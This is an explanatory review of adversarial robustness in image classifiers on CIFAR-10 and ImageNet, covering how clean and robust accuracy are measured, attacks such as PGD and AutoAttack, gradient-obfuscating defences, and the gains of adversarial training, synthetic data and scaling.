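# Clean accuracy and adversarial robustness on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet: adversarial training, diffusion purification and zero-shot defences compared

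## How clean and robust accuracy are measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually by too little for a person to notice, to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, are the best-studied case. Three families of defence have drawn much of the attention: training the classifier on attacked images, cleaning each image with a generative model before classifying it, and relying on a large image-text model that was not trained on the dataset in question. These defences are hard to compare. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, put the literature at more than 3,000 papers and observed that it is often unclear which defences help and which only make the usual attacks fail.

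A colour photograph of a cat, 32 pixels on a side, is stored as 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. If each number moves up or down by at most 8, a person still plainly sees a cat, at worst a slightly grainy one, but a classifier with ordinary training may label it a truck. Random changes of that size rarely do this, so the attacker has to choose the direction for each number that makes a mistake more likely. In the package notes for *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues list a standard network that labels 94.78% of ordinary test images correctly and 0.00% of attacked ones.

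### Two accuracies and a budget

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under a stated attack. An image that the classifier mislabels without an attack counts as an error in both, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

A robust accuracy means little without its threat model, the statement of what the attacker may change and what the attacker knows. The usual assumption is a white-box attacker, who has the classifier's architecture, its weights and the details of any defence. What the attacker may change is the perturbation budget, written ε. If δ is the list of changes to the pixel values, the two common budgets are

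$$\ell_\infty:\ \max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \qquad\qquad \ell_2:\ \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2} \le \varepsilon$$

The ℓ∞ budget lets an attacker change every pixel value by up to ε. The ℓ2 budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, so an attacker can concentrate it on a few pixels or spread it thinly over many. Software usually rescales pixel values to the range 0 to 1, so authors write a change of eight brightness levels as 8/255.

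Most published figures come from two datasets. CIFAR-10 has ten classes and 10,000 test images of 32×32 pixels, and its usual perturbation budgets are 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and 50,000 validation images, which most classifiers take in at 224×224 pixels, and its usual ℓ∞ budget is 4/255. Croce and colleagues use budgets from the literature, which researchers chose so that the true label should survive any permitted change. They apply 4/255 to every ImageNet classifier regardless of input resolution, but acknowledge that the attacker's search space is then not fully comparable between models.

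Croce and colleagues define robust accuracy as worst-case accuracy, the share of images for which no permitted change causes an error. They note that computing it exactly is intractable in general, and NP-hard for ℓp budgets even when the network has a single layer, so researchers estimate it by running attacks. A successful attack proves that the model is not robust on that image, but a failed attack leaves open whether a better one would have worked. Robust accuracy measured this way is therefore an upper bound on the worst-case figure, and further attacks can only lower it. Certified methods prove that no permitted change can alter the label, which gives a lower bound, often far below the true value.

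### Projected gradient descent

Most attacks build on projected gradient descent, or PGD. Training a network means adjusting its weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. PGD leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to raise the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step of it as

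$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)$$

Here x is the original image, xᵗ the altered image after t steps, y the correct label, θ the weights and α the step size. The attacker runs the current image through the network, computes the loss, and works backwards to its gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would change as each pixel value increases. The function sgn keeps only the sign of each rate, so every value moves by exactly α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then pulls back any value that has left the permitted set 𝒮 around the original.

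Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network against a seven-step attack with a budget of 8 levels and a step size of 2. A pixel value of 120 in the original image can end anywhere from 112 to 128. If the attack randomly starts that value at 123 and the loss keeps rising as the value increases, the first three steps take it to 125, 127 and 129. The projection then returns it to 128, where it stays unless the gradient changes sign.

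Their results show how much measured robust accuracy depends on the attack. The trained network had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. Its robust accuracy was 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step of the full size ε, but fell to 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. The network and the budget were the same in all three tests, so reporting only the single-step result would have overstated robust accuracy by at least ten points.

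They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that an attacker who uses only gradients will not find much better changes to an image than PGD does. The conjecture has held up fairly well for their own network. Croce and Hein (2020) tested that group's CIFAR-10 model much more thoroughly in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, and its robust accuracy fell from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. For many other defences it fell much further.

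### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein traced many bad evaluations to two features of ordinary PGD, its fixed step size and its usual loss, cross-entropy. The step size strongly affects the outcome, and each author has to tune it. When a network puts nearly all its probability on the correct class, the gradient of cross-entropy is so small that computer arithmetic rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction in which to move the input. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant is enough to cause this without changing any of its decisions.

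Their remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks whose settings nobody adjusts from one defence to the next:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss. It starts with a step of 2ε and halves it when progress stalls, each time resuming from the best image so far.
- Auto-PGD on a loss of Croce and Hein's own, the difference of logits ratio. It pushes the image towards each of nine wrong classes in turn.
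- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that flips the decision. The attack succeeds if that change fits within the budget.
- Square Attack, a random search that changes square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help. It uses the output scores and no gradients, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

In its plain form the new loss is

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

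where z_y is the score of the correct class and z_π₁ and z_π₃ are the highest and third-highest scores. A constant that multiplies all the scores cancels out of the fraction, so inflating them no longer hides the gradient. Nine target classes cover every wrong answer on CIFAR-10 but only nine of 999 on ImageNet, which makes this part of the test less exhaustive there.

An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Croce and Hein ran the attacks on 49 deterministic models from recent papers and measured lower robust accuracy than published for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. Their results for the four CIFAR-10 models below show why one attack is not enough. The budget is 8/255 for the models of Mądry and Pang and 0.031, slightly smaller, for those of Atzmon and Xiao. All figures below are percentages.

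| Model | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, new loss | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Authors' own figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| Pang and colleagues | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

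The three gradient-based attacks give results within half a point of each other on the adversarially trained model in the top row, but their results differ widely on the other models. The model of Pang and colleagues appears almost immune when tested with only the cross-entropy attack, but it has no robustness.

### The three families of defence

Adversarial training replaces the training images with attacked versions, generated afresh throughout training, so that the weights minimise the loss under the worst change the attack can produce. The result is an ordinary classifier that always gives the same answer for the same image and has gradients that are easy to compute, so AutoAttack is well suited to testing it.

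Purification tries to remove the attack before classification, and its best-known modern form uses a diffusion model, the kind of generative model behind many image generators. To train one, researchers take a clean image x, choose a noise level t and mix in random noise z:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,z$$

The number ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t grows, so the image gradually disappears into noise. A network learns to predict the noise from the mixture. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time until an image remains. A purifier instead adds a moderate amount of noise to the suspect image, enough to mask the attacker's small changes, then runs the denoising steps from that point to produce a clean-looking picture for an unmodified classifier. Too little noise leaves some of the attack in place, and too much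 also removes details the classifier needs, so the noise level trades robust accuracy against clean accuracy.

The third family starts from CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has two networks, one for images and one for text, that each turn their input into a list of numbers called an embedding. OpenAI trained them on several hundred million captioned images so that an image and its own caption get similar embeddings and mismatched pairs get dissimilar ones. To classify a CIFAR-10 image, CLIP embeds ten sentences, one per class, such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a ship", and picks the sentence whose embedding is closest in direction to the image's. The classes can be changed by editing the sentences.

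This is zero-shot classification, where "zero-shot" means that the model was not trained on the dataset being tested, though it may have seen images of the same classes in pretraining. CLIP can still be attacked, because the similarity between image and sentence is a smooth function of the pixels and PGD can lower it like any other score. Zero-shot defences either fine-tune CLIP on attacked images from one dataset and test it on others, or leave its weights unchanged and act at inference time.

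### Defences that mislead the gradient

A gradient attack can fail because the classifier is robust, or because the gradient is useless even though changes to the input could still fool the classifier. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, named the second case obfuscated gradients. They developed attacks for three types of obfuscated gradient, tested them on the nine defences accepted that year by ICLR, a leading conference, and got around seven. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) sorts the types by cause: a step that breaks the gradient, randomness, and long chains of computation.

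A defence can break the gradient simply by rounding pixel values. If it rounds each value to the nearest multiple of 32, a tiny change to the input usually leaves the rounded values unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Attackers can get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). They run the real rounding step when classifying the image, but replace it with a simple stand-in when computing the gradient, such as a function that returns its input unchanged. Since rounding moves each value only a little, the stand-in's gradient is a decent guide.

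Randomised defences pose a different problem. If a defence adds fresh noise to each image, a step that raises the loss for one draw of the noise may do nothing for the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many draws, so that the attacker follows a direction that raises the loss on average. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients per step when they tested randomised defences. One of these was ME-Net, an early relative of purification that deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. Yang and colleagues had reported 52.8% robust accuracy for their version with adversarial training. Croce and Hein got 26.3%, on 1,000 test images because the defence was so slow to run.

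Diffusion purifiers are hard to evaluate because they are random and run for many steps. When computing gradients, fifty denoising steps in front of a classifier act as one extremely deep network, and the gradient can vanish or explode on its way through. The standard method also needs a lot of memory, because it stores the intermediate results of every step. An attacker with limited hardware may differentiate through only a few steps, or replace the whole purifier with a BPDA stand-in. Either shortcut gives only an approximate gradient, which weakens the attack and overstates robust accuracy. A sound evaluation computes the full gradient through every step, recomputing intermediate results where memory runs out, and averages over random draws. With 50 denoising steps, 20 draws and 100 attack steps, this takes 100,000 forward passes through the diffusion model per image, plus the backward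 passes.

An easy check for misleading gradients is whether Square Attack, which doesn't use them, breaks images that the gradient attacks could not. An attacker who has the gradient could always ignore it and search at random, so having it should never be a disadvantage. The standard example is the model of Xiao and colleagues in the table. Square Attack alone cut its robust accuracy to 20.44%, while the best gradient-based attack left it at 32.34%. Croce and colleagues then ran Square Attack from 30 random starts, which lowered robust accuracy from AutoAttack's 18.50% to 7.40%. Xiao and colleagues had claimed 52.4%. AutoAttack has since printed a warning whenever Square Attack lowers the result by more than 0.2 points.

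The absence of a warning is much weaker evidence. Random search is a weak attack when the model's gradients are useful. It left the model of Pang and colleagues with 35.82% robust accuracy, while two other attacks reduced it to zero. For an unusual defence, the better test is an adaptive attack, designed specifically against that defence with full knowledge of how it works.

### How many images

Strong attacks are slow, which limits how many images researchers test. In *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) timed AutoAttack at 5.4 hours for 1,000 images on one large ImageNet model, using a single Nvidia H100 data-centre chip. Evaluations of purifiers often use only a few hundred images.

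Suppose a defence keeps 47% of 512 images correct under attack. If those 512 are a random sample of the test set, the 95% interval around the figure is roughly

$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.47\times 0.53}{512}} \approx \pm\,0.043$$

or about 4.3 percentage points either way, from 42.7% to 51.3%. A rival defence that scores 50% on a different sample of 512 has not shown itself to be better. With 5,000 images the interval narrows to about 1.4 points, and with the full 10,000 of CIFAR-10 to about one. Two defences that face the same 512 images allow a somewhat sharper comparison, since both meet the same easy and hard cases. The luck of the attack's own random choices matters far less, at least for deterministic classifiers: Croce and colleagues repeated AutoAttack with four random seeds on four models and found standard deviations below 0.02 points.

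Sampling error can make measured robust accuracy too high or too low, but a weak attack can only make it too high. Testing on more images does not correct the error from a weak attack.

### What RobustBench admits

RobustBench is the closest thing the field has to a standard benchmark. Its maintainers run AutoAttack on each submitted model themselves (on a fixed random subset of 5,000 images for ImageNet) and list the resulting accuracy. If another attack has reduced accuracy further, they also list that lower figure as the best known robust accuracy.

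The leaderboard is still used as a reference, but its entries are dated. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 98 CIFAR-10 models and 30 ImageNet models on it for the ℓ∞ budgets in July 2026, the newest from 2024. The highest AutoAttack score on CIFAR-10 was 75.28%, for MeanSparse, which had 93.6% clean accuracy. A MeanSparse model also led on ImageNet, with 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy. The package notes of Croce and colleagues give the same CIFAR-10 model only 73.10%, which puts it second. The notes probably list the best known robust accuracy, since for at least two older models they match the leaderboard's column for that figure and not its AutoAttack column. If so, another attack has already reduced the top CIFAR-10 model's robust accuracy to about two points below its AutoAttack score. In 2026, Wang and colleagues still used PGD and AutoAttack as references but did not treat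 either as the ground truth.

Croce and colleagues accept only classifiers whose gradients are generally non-zero, that classify images without randomness, and that run no optimisation loop while doing so. They explained that no standard test has proved reliable for other defences, and that they preferred trustworthy figures to wider coverage. They promised to relax the rules once such a test exists, but the package notes still list all three.

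A diffusion purifier that draws fresh noise for each image breaks the rule against randomness. The 2020 paper excluded two other purification methods because they optimise at test time: Defense-GAN, which fits the output of a generative network to each image, and an online purifier by Shi and colleagues. Plain CLIP with a fixed set of sentences, by contrast, is deterministic and differentiable. None of the rules concerns training data, so a CLIP model made robust by fine-tuning seems to qualify, but none of the 75 defended CIFAR-10 models in the package notes is a CLIP model. A defence that searches for a better image or embedding at test time breaks the rule against optimisation loops. The only recorded robust accuracies for purifiers and most CLIP defences therefore come from the papers that introduced them and from later critics who designed attacks against them.

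## Adversarial training on CIFAR-10

Adversarial training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss after an attacker has changed each image as harmfully as the budget allows:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues formulated adversarial training as a min-max problem. The inner maximisation is an attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the images the attack produces. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, note that the competitive models on RobustBench still rely on adversarial training.

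### One training step

Adversarial training approximates the inner maximisation with PGD. *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the general procedure. With the settings now usual on CIFAR-10, the training program draws a batch of perhaps 1,024 images and shifts every pixel value by a random amount within the budget of 8/255. It then takes ten PGD steps of size 2/255 on each image, keeping the weights fixed. Next, it computes the loss on the attacked images with their original labels and updates the weights to lower it. It discards the attacked images after each update because the next one needs attacks on the new weights.

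Mądry and colleagues justified this alternation with a theorem from optimisation, which states that the gradient of the loss at the worst-case image also gives a descent direction for the worst-case loss. The theorem assumes that the attack has found the true maximum, which PGD cannot guarantee. A network trained against a weak attack can learn to resist only that attack. When training uses a single-step attack to save time, accuracy against PGD can collapse partway through while accuracy against the single-step attack keeps rising, a failure called catastrophic overfitting.

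The ten attack steps take a lot of computation. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) measures this in forward passes, where one forward pass means running the network once on each image. An ordinary training step takes the equivalent of about three forward passes, and the paper's adversarial training step takes about 27. The attack accounts for 21 of these, with one pass on the clean images and then a forward and a backward pass for each of the ten steps. The weight update takes the other six, about twice as many as in ordinary training, because the loss compares the network's output on the clean and attacked versions of each image.

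### TRADES

That loss is TRADES, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues published in 2019. It rests on a simple way of dividing up the errors:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}$$

The natural error is the share of images that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but would get wrong after some permitted change, because these images lie too close to the boundary between two classes. Measured boundary error is therefore clean accuracy minus robust accuracy. The Mądry network, with 87.14% clean and 44.04% robust accuracy, has a natural error of 12.86% and a boundary error of 43.10%.

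TRADES gives each kind of error its own term in the loss:

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big)\;+\;\beta\,\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\big\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)$$

Here f_θ(x) is the list of class probabilities that the network gives for image x. The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss on the clean image. In the second, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two lists of probabilities agree and grows as they differ more. The true label y does not appear in the second term, so the training attack moves the network's output away from its prediction on the clean image, whether or not that prediction was right. β sets the weight of stability relative to correctness.

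Suppose one network correctly classifies a photograph of a cat with 90% probability, which an attack lowers to 60%. A less confident network gives 70% before the attack and 60% after it. With only two classes, the cross-entropy terms are 0.105 and 0.357, and the KL terms are 0.226 and 0.022. At β = 1 the more confident network has the lower total loss, 0.33 against 0.38. At β = 5 the less confident network has the lower loss, 0.46 against 1.24. A large β therefore favours predictions that are less confident but change less under attack, and some clean images near a decision boundary end up misclassified.

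In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues found only partial support for the standard expectation that raising β lowers clean accuracy and raises robust accuracy. They trained a Vision Transformer (ViT) at five values of β and tested it with AutoAttack. A ViT cuts an image into small patches and uses attention to combine information from all of them.

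| β | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Boundary error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.21 | 71.22 | 23.99 |
| 3 | 94.35 | 71.31 | 23.04 |
| 4 | 94.07 | 71.06 | 23.01 |
| 5 | 93.39 | 70.98 | 22.41 |
| 6 | 93.07 | 70.69 | 22.38 |

Raising β from 2 to 6 reduces the boundary error by 1.6 points but adds 2.1 points of natural error, so robust accuracy ends up half a point lower. Above β = 3, both clean and robust accuracy fall. Each row seems to come from a single training run, so the 0.09-point difference in robust accuracy between β = 2 and β = 3 may well be noise, but clean accuracy falls too steadily for noise to explain it. In 2023, Wang, Pang and colleagues found that β = 5 gave the highest robust accuracy for WideResNets, the convolutional networks that dominate this benchmark. The best β therefore seems to depend on the architecture, and comparing two defences at a single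 β can mislead.

### What each change added

The RobustBench leaderboard measures the gains with the same attack suite throughout. The two numbers in a WideResNet's name give its depth and its width relative to the basic design, so WideResNet-34-10 has 34 layers and is ten times as wide. Using this network, Zhang and colleagues' method, TRADES, achieved robust accuracy 9.0 points higher and clean accuracy 2.2 points lower than Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, although the TRADES perturbation budget of 0.031 was slightly smaller than 8/255.

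Some of that gain may have come from when training stopped. Adversarially trained networks show robust overfitting, which Huang and colleagues describe as robust accuracy on test images getting worse during training while the training loss still falls and clean accuracy stays stable. In 2020 Rice, Wong and Kolter argued that ordinary adversarial training, stopped at the right moment, could match TRADES. Their network has 85.34% clean and 53.42% robust accuracy on the leaderboard, slightly better than TRADES on both, though it is twice as wide.

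Overfitting suggests a shortage of data, and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) added 500,000 images from the much larger collection from which CIFAR-10 was selected, and labelled them with an ordinary classifier. Their network was smaller than Zhang and colleagues', but its clean accuracy was 4.8 points higher and its robust accuracy 6.5 points higher. Gowal and colleagues (2020) isolated the effect of the data better by training the same network, WideResNet-70-16, with and without extra real images. The extra images added 5.8 points of clean accuracy and 8.7 of robust accuracy.

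Real images of the ten CIFAR-10 classes are scarce, so in 2021 Gowal and colleagues used a diffusion model to generate 100 million synthetic ones and trained the same architecture on them. Robust accuracy was 66.10%, marginally above their result with extra real images, while clean accuracy was 2.4 points lower. Quantity alone added little, since a similar WideResNet-70-16 that Rebuffi and colleagues had trained with only one million synthetic images had already reached 64.20% robust accuracy.

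The quality of the generated images mattered more than their number. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) switched to a newer diffusion model, EDM, and generated 50 million images, half as many as Gowal and colleagues. Clean accuracy rose by 4.5 points to 93.25%, and robust accuracy by 4.6 points to 70.69%. Other training settings may account for some of these gains. The boundary error, which is the gap between clean and robust accuracy, hardly changed. Later in 2023, Peng and colleagues kept the synthetic data and redesigned the network. Clean accuracy rose by 0.02 points to 93.27%, and robust accuracy by 0.38 points to 71.07%.

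The table gives the best known robust accuracy for each model on the leaderboard, in percent.

| Work | Network | Added images | Clean | Robust | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 87.14 | 44.04 | 43.10 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 84.92 | 53.08 | 31.84 |
| Carmon and colleagues, 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | 500,000 real | 89.69 | 59.53 | 30.16 |
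| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | none | 85.29 | 57.14 | 28.15 |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | real | 91.10 | 65.87 | 25.23 |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million synthetic | 88.74 | 66.10 | 22.64 |
| Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25 | 70.69 | 22.56 |
| Peng and colleagues, 2023 | modified WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.27 | 71.07 | 22.20 |

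Synthetic data helps a lot, which is odd because the diffusion model of Wang, Pang and colleagues was trained on CIFAR-10 alone. Wu and colleagues trained a ViT on different mixtures of real and generated images and tested it with 40 steps of PGD. Training on real images alone gave 77.16% clean and 56.85% robust accuracy, while generated images alone gave 94.41% and 73.56%. The best robust accuracy, 73.77%, came from a mixture of nine generated images for every real one. A ViT is an extreme case, because it overfits small datasets more readily than a convolutional network does.

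Huang and colleagues compared the internal features of networks trained with and without synthetic data. They suggest that synthetic images lead a network to use fewer independent directions in its feature space, and that such features generalise better. Theorems on sample size give a separate reason to expect robust training to need more data than ordinary training.

### How far scaling goes

Bartoldson and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory fitted scaling laws to estimate how much adversarial training would gain from unlimited increases in the number and quality of training images. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a network's loss from its size and the amount of training data.

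They trained eight WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on synthetic datasets of 5 to 100 million images, so that a network saw almost every image only once. The images came in seven quality levels, measured by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero for a perfect match. Five of the sets came from EDM, run for 5 to 20 denoising steps, and the other two came from different generators. FID ranged from 35.54 (worst) to 1.65 (best). The study took 238 training runs and more than 10²² floating-point operations.

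Their main fit has the same form as a well-known scaling law for language models, with extra factors for image quality. For N parameters and D training images it is

$$L=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}}+0.48\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16}$$

L is the TRADES loss, with β = 5, on test images under 40 steps of PGD. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. The third remains however large both become, but it is lower when the images are of higher quality. The formula also predicted the loss well for two image qualities left out of the fit.

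Since training takes close to 7,822 × N × D operations, the formula also gives the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation between network size and dataset size. With good synthetic images, the two should grow at roughly the same rate. By that standard, Wang, Pang and colleagues had trained too large a network on too few images. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million. Robust accuracy rose by 0.9 points to 71.59%, while clean accuracy fell by 0.14 points to 93.11%.

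Their best model is a WideResNet-94-16 with 366 million parameters, somewhat larger than any network in the fit. They trained it on 500 million images, with one real CIFAR-10 image for every seven synthetic ones, which were drawn from a set of 300 million. It has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, gains of 0.41 and 2.64 points over Peng and colleagues. Most of the gain in robust accuracy came from a smaller boundary error, which fell to 19.97 points, whereas most of the gains from EDM did not.

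### The predicted plateau

With perfect synthetic images (FID 0) and unlimited N and D, the predicted loss falls to its minimum of 0.48. Bartoldson and colleagues use a straight-line fit to convert this loss to about 90% robust accuracy. At an FID of 1.65, the quality of their best generator, the same calculation gives a maximum of about 84%.

Progress towards the ceiling is slow because the exponents are small. Ten times the computation removes only about a quarter of the loss above the floor, which would add two to three points to the best model's robust accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance, which they put at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. That is about 700 million times what their best model used, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

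The number is extrapolated over almost nine orders of magnitude, so its exact exponent is unreliable. The ceiling also depends on the formula. A second version, which lets poor data cause overfitting, has a loss floor of 0.52, which converts to about 87% robust accuracy. A third method fits a plain power law with no floor. At 10²⁵ operations on images with an FID of 1.76, it predicts a loss of 0.50, while the two formulas with floors predict 0.61 and 0.63. Using the conversion from Bartoldson and colleagues, these losses correspond to about 88%, 80% and 79% robust accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues regard the three approaches as broadly in agreement, and the approaches do agree on how to divide computation between network and data. However, their predictions of robust accuracy at this very large compute budget differ by up to nine points, which seems a substantial disagreement. The conversion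 is also an extrapolation at such low losses.

The evidence is stronger for slow returns than for a ceiling at any particular value. But the evidence for slow returns comes only from WideResNets trained on CIFAR-10 with one recipe, and a better recipe would shift the curve.

### Images that no longer fit their labels

A ceiling below 100% could come from a flawed fit or a flawed test. To check the test, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 CIFAR-10 images that their best model got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the team labelled the attacked versions, marking each answer as low or high confidence, and then labelled the clean versions. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked versions.

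The three people labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly on average, and GPT-4 labelled 44% correctly. Assuming people would have labelled the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, the human average over the whole test set is 90.46%. This is close to the 90% ceiling from the main scaling law, and Bartoldson and colleagues take the agreement as support for both figures.

They also counted each attacked image as valid if at least two of the four labellers got it right, or if one got it right with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images, about 7.3% of the test set. In 39% of these, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. Some of the attacks had turned a horse or cat into a recognisable dog or bird without changing any pixel value by more than 8 levels. The other invalid images showed nothing clear. When they dropped the invalid images, their model's robust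 accuracy rose from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the human average rose to 96.46%.

The small number of labellers is a much bigger problem than the number of images. Sampling error over 2,629 images moves the human average by only about half a point on the scale of the full test set. But three labellers from one laboratory, who knew the dataset and presumably what the study was about, provide little evidence of how much people in general differ.

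The attack also didn't cause all of the 10%. The labellers' accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean versions. If that means percentage points, they still got about 11% of the clean images wrong. Those nearly 300 images would account for almost three of the 9.5 points of human error. CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and some are hard for anyone to classify.

Two further assumptions push the human figure up. AutoAttack aimed its changes at a network, and an attack aimed at people might fool them more often. Also, nobody checked the 7,371 images that the network got right. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge both points and describe 90.46% as an upper bound on average human performance, so it isn't directly comparable with a network's robust accuracy. The figure matches the scaling law to within half a point, but this looks partly like luck, because their second formula puts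 the ceiling at 87%.

Still, the study supports its most interesting claim, that a budget of 8/255 sometimes changes what a picture shows. A modest number of clear cases is enough for that, and in over 280 the network and most of the people agreed on the same wrong class. The study doesn't establish whether the useful ceiling is 87%, 90% or 95%. The 79.49% is also hard to compare with other scores, because the 727 images come from attacks on one network, and attacks on another would spoil a somewhat different set. The problem may also affect training. Bartoldson and colleagues show a picture of a horse that the ordinary ten-step training attack turned into something between a horse and a dog, which the network would then have had to learn as a horse.

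### The record since 2024

As of April 2026, RobustBench still ranked Bartoldson and colleagues' model first, at 73.71% robust accuracy. The MeanSparse model, which has a higher AutoAttack score, is the same network with an added operation that suppresses small deviations of its internal features from their average. According to RobustBench, its accuracy falls to 73.10% under Auto-PGD combined with BPDA, so the network's best known robust accuracy is slightly lower with MeanSparse than without it. The same happened when MeanSparse's inventors applied it to Peng and colleagues' network. The score rose from 71.07% to an apparent 72.08%, then fell to 68.94% under the better attack.

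An earlier add-on, based on differential equations, fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers reused attack images made for the underlying network. A small gain from an add-on to an adversarially trained network therefore deserves little trust until someone has attacked the add-on specifically.

Wu and colleagues trained a larger ViT, with 302 million parameters, from scratch, using the 50 million EDM images of Wang, Pang and colleagues and TRADES with β = 3. It reached 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% robust accuracy under AutoAttack (74.94% in a second table of the same paper). This appears to be the highest published robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 among results that no later attack has lowered. It is 1.26 points higher than the result of Bartoldson and colleagues, who used a larger network and more, slightly better synthetic images.

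Much of this accuracy came from long training. The same ViT had 94.75% clean and 72.17% robust accuracy after 2,000 epochs, and reached its final figures after 10,000. If an epoch is 50,000 images, as is usual in this field, the model processed 500 million images, as many as Bartoldson and colleagues' best model. At the speed Wu and colleagues report, the run would take about 43 hours on a large cluster of Google TPUs.

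The record also comes more from higher clean accuracy than from greater resistance to attack. The ViT's clean accuracy is 2.08 points higher than the older model's, but its boundary error, the share of images it classifies correctly only until they are attacked, is slightly larger, at 20.79 points against 19.97. Its lower β probably contributes to this, so the two results do not isolate the effect of the architecture. The optimiser does not seem to explain the difference, since Wu and colleagues' optimiser raised robust accuracy on a WideResNet-28-10 only from 67.31% to 67.42%.

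The 74.97% is self-reported, and the model was not on the April 2026 leaderboard. But AutoAttack is well suited to a plain, adversarially trained ViT, and for such networks RobustBench's best known figure is usually within a tenth of a point of the AutoAttack score. An independent run would probably give a result within a fraction of a point of this one.

Huang and colleagues have since trained networks with the TRADES loss plus a term that encourages the network's features on an attacked image to resemble those that a frozen diffusion model computes for the same image. They report consistent gains in clean and robust accuracy, but the networks they tested on CIFAR-10 were smaller than the ones that hold the accuracy records.

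Robust CIFAR-10 models are still less accurate on clean images than ordinary ones, though the gap has narrowed. Bunzel found that the leaderboard's robust models were on average 12.0 points behind the best ordinary classifier, which reaches 99.50%. The ten most robust were 5.9 points behind, and the ViT of Wu and colleagues would be 3.7 points behind. Part of the gap arises because the best ordinary classifiers use stronger architectures. For the 41 robust models where Bunzel could find an ordinary network with exactly the same architecture, the average gap was 7.9 points.

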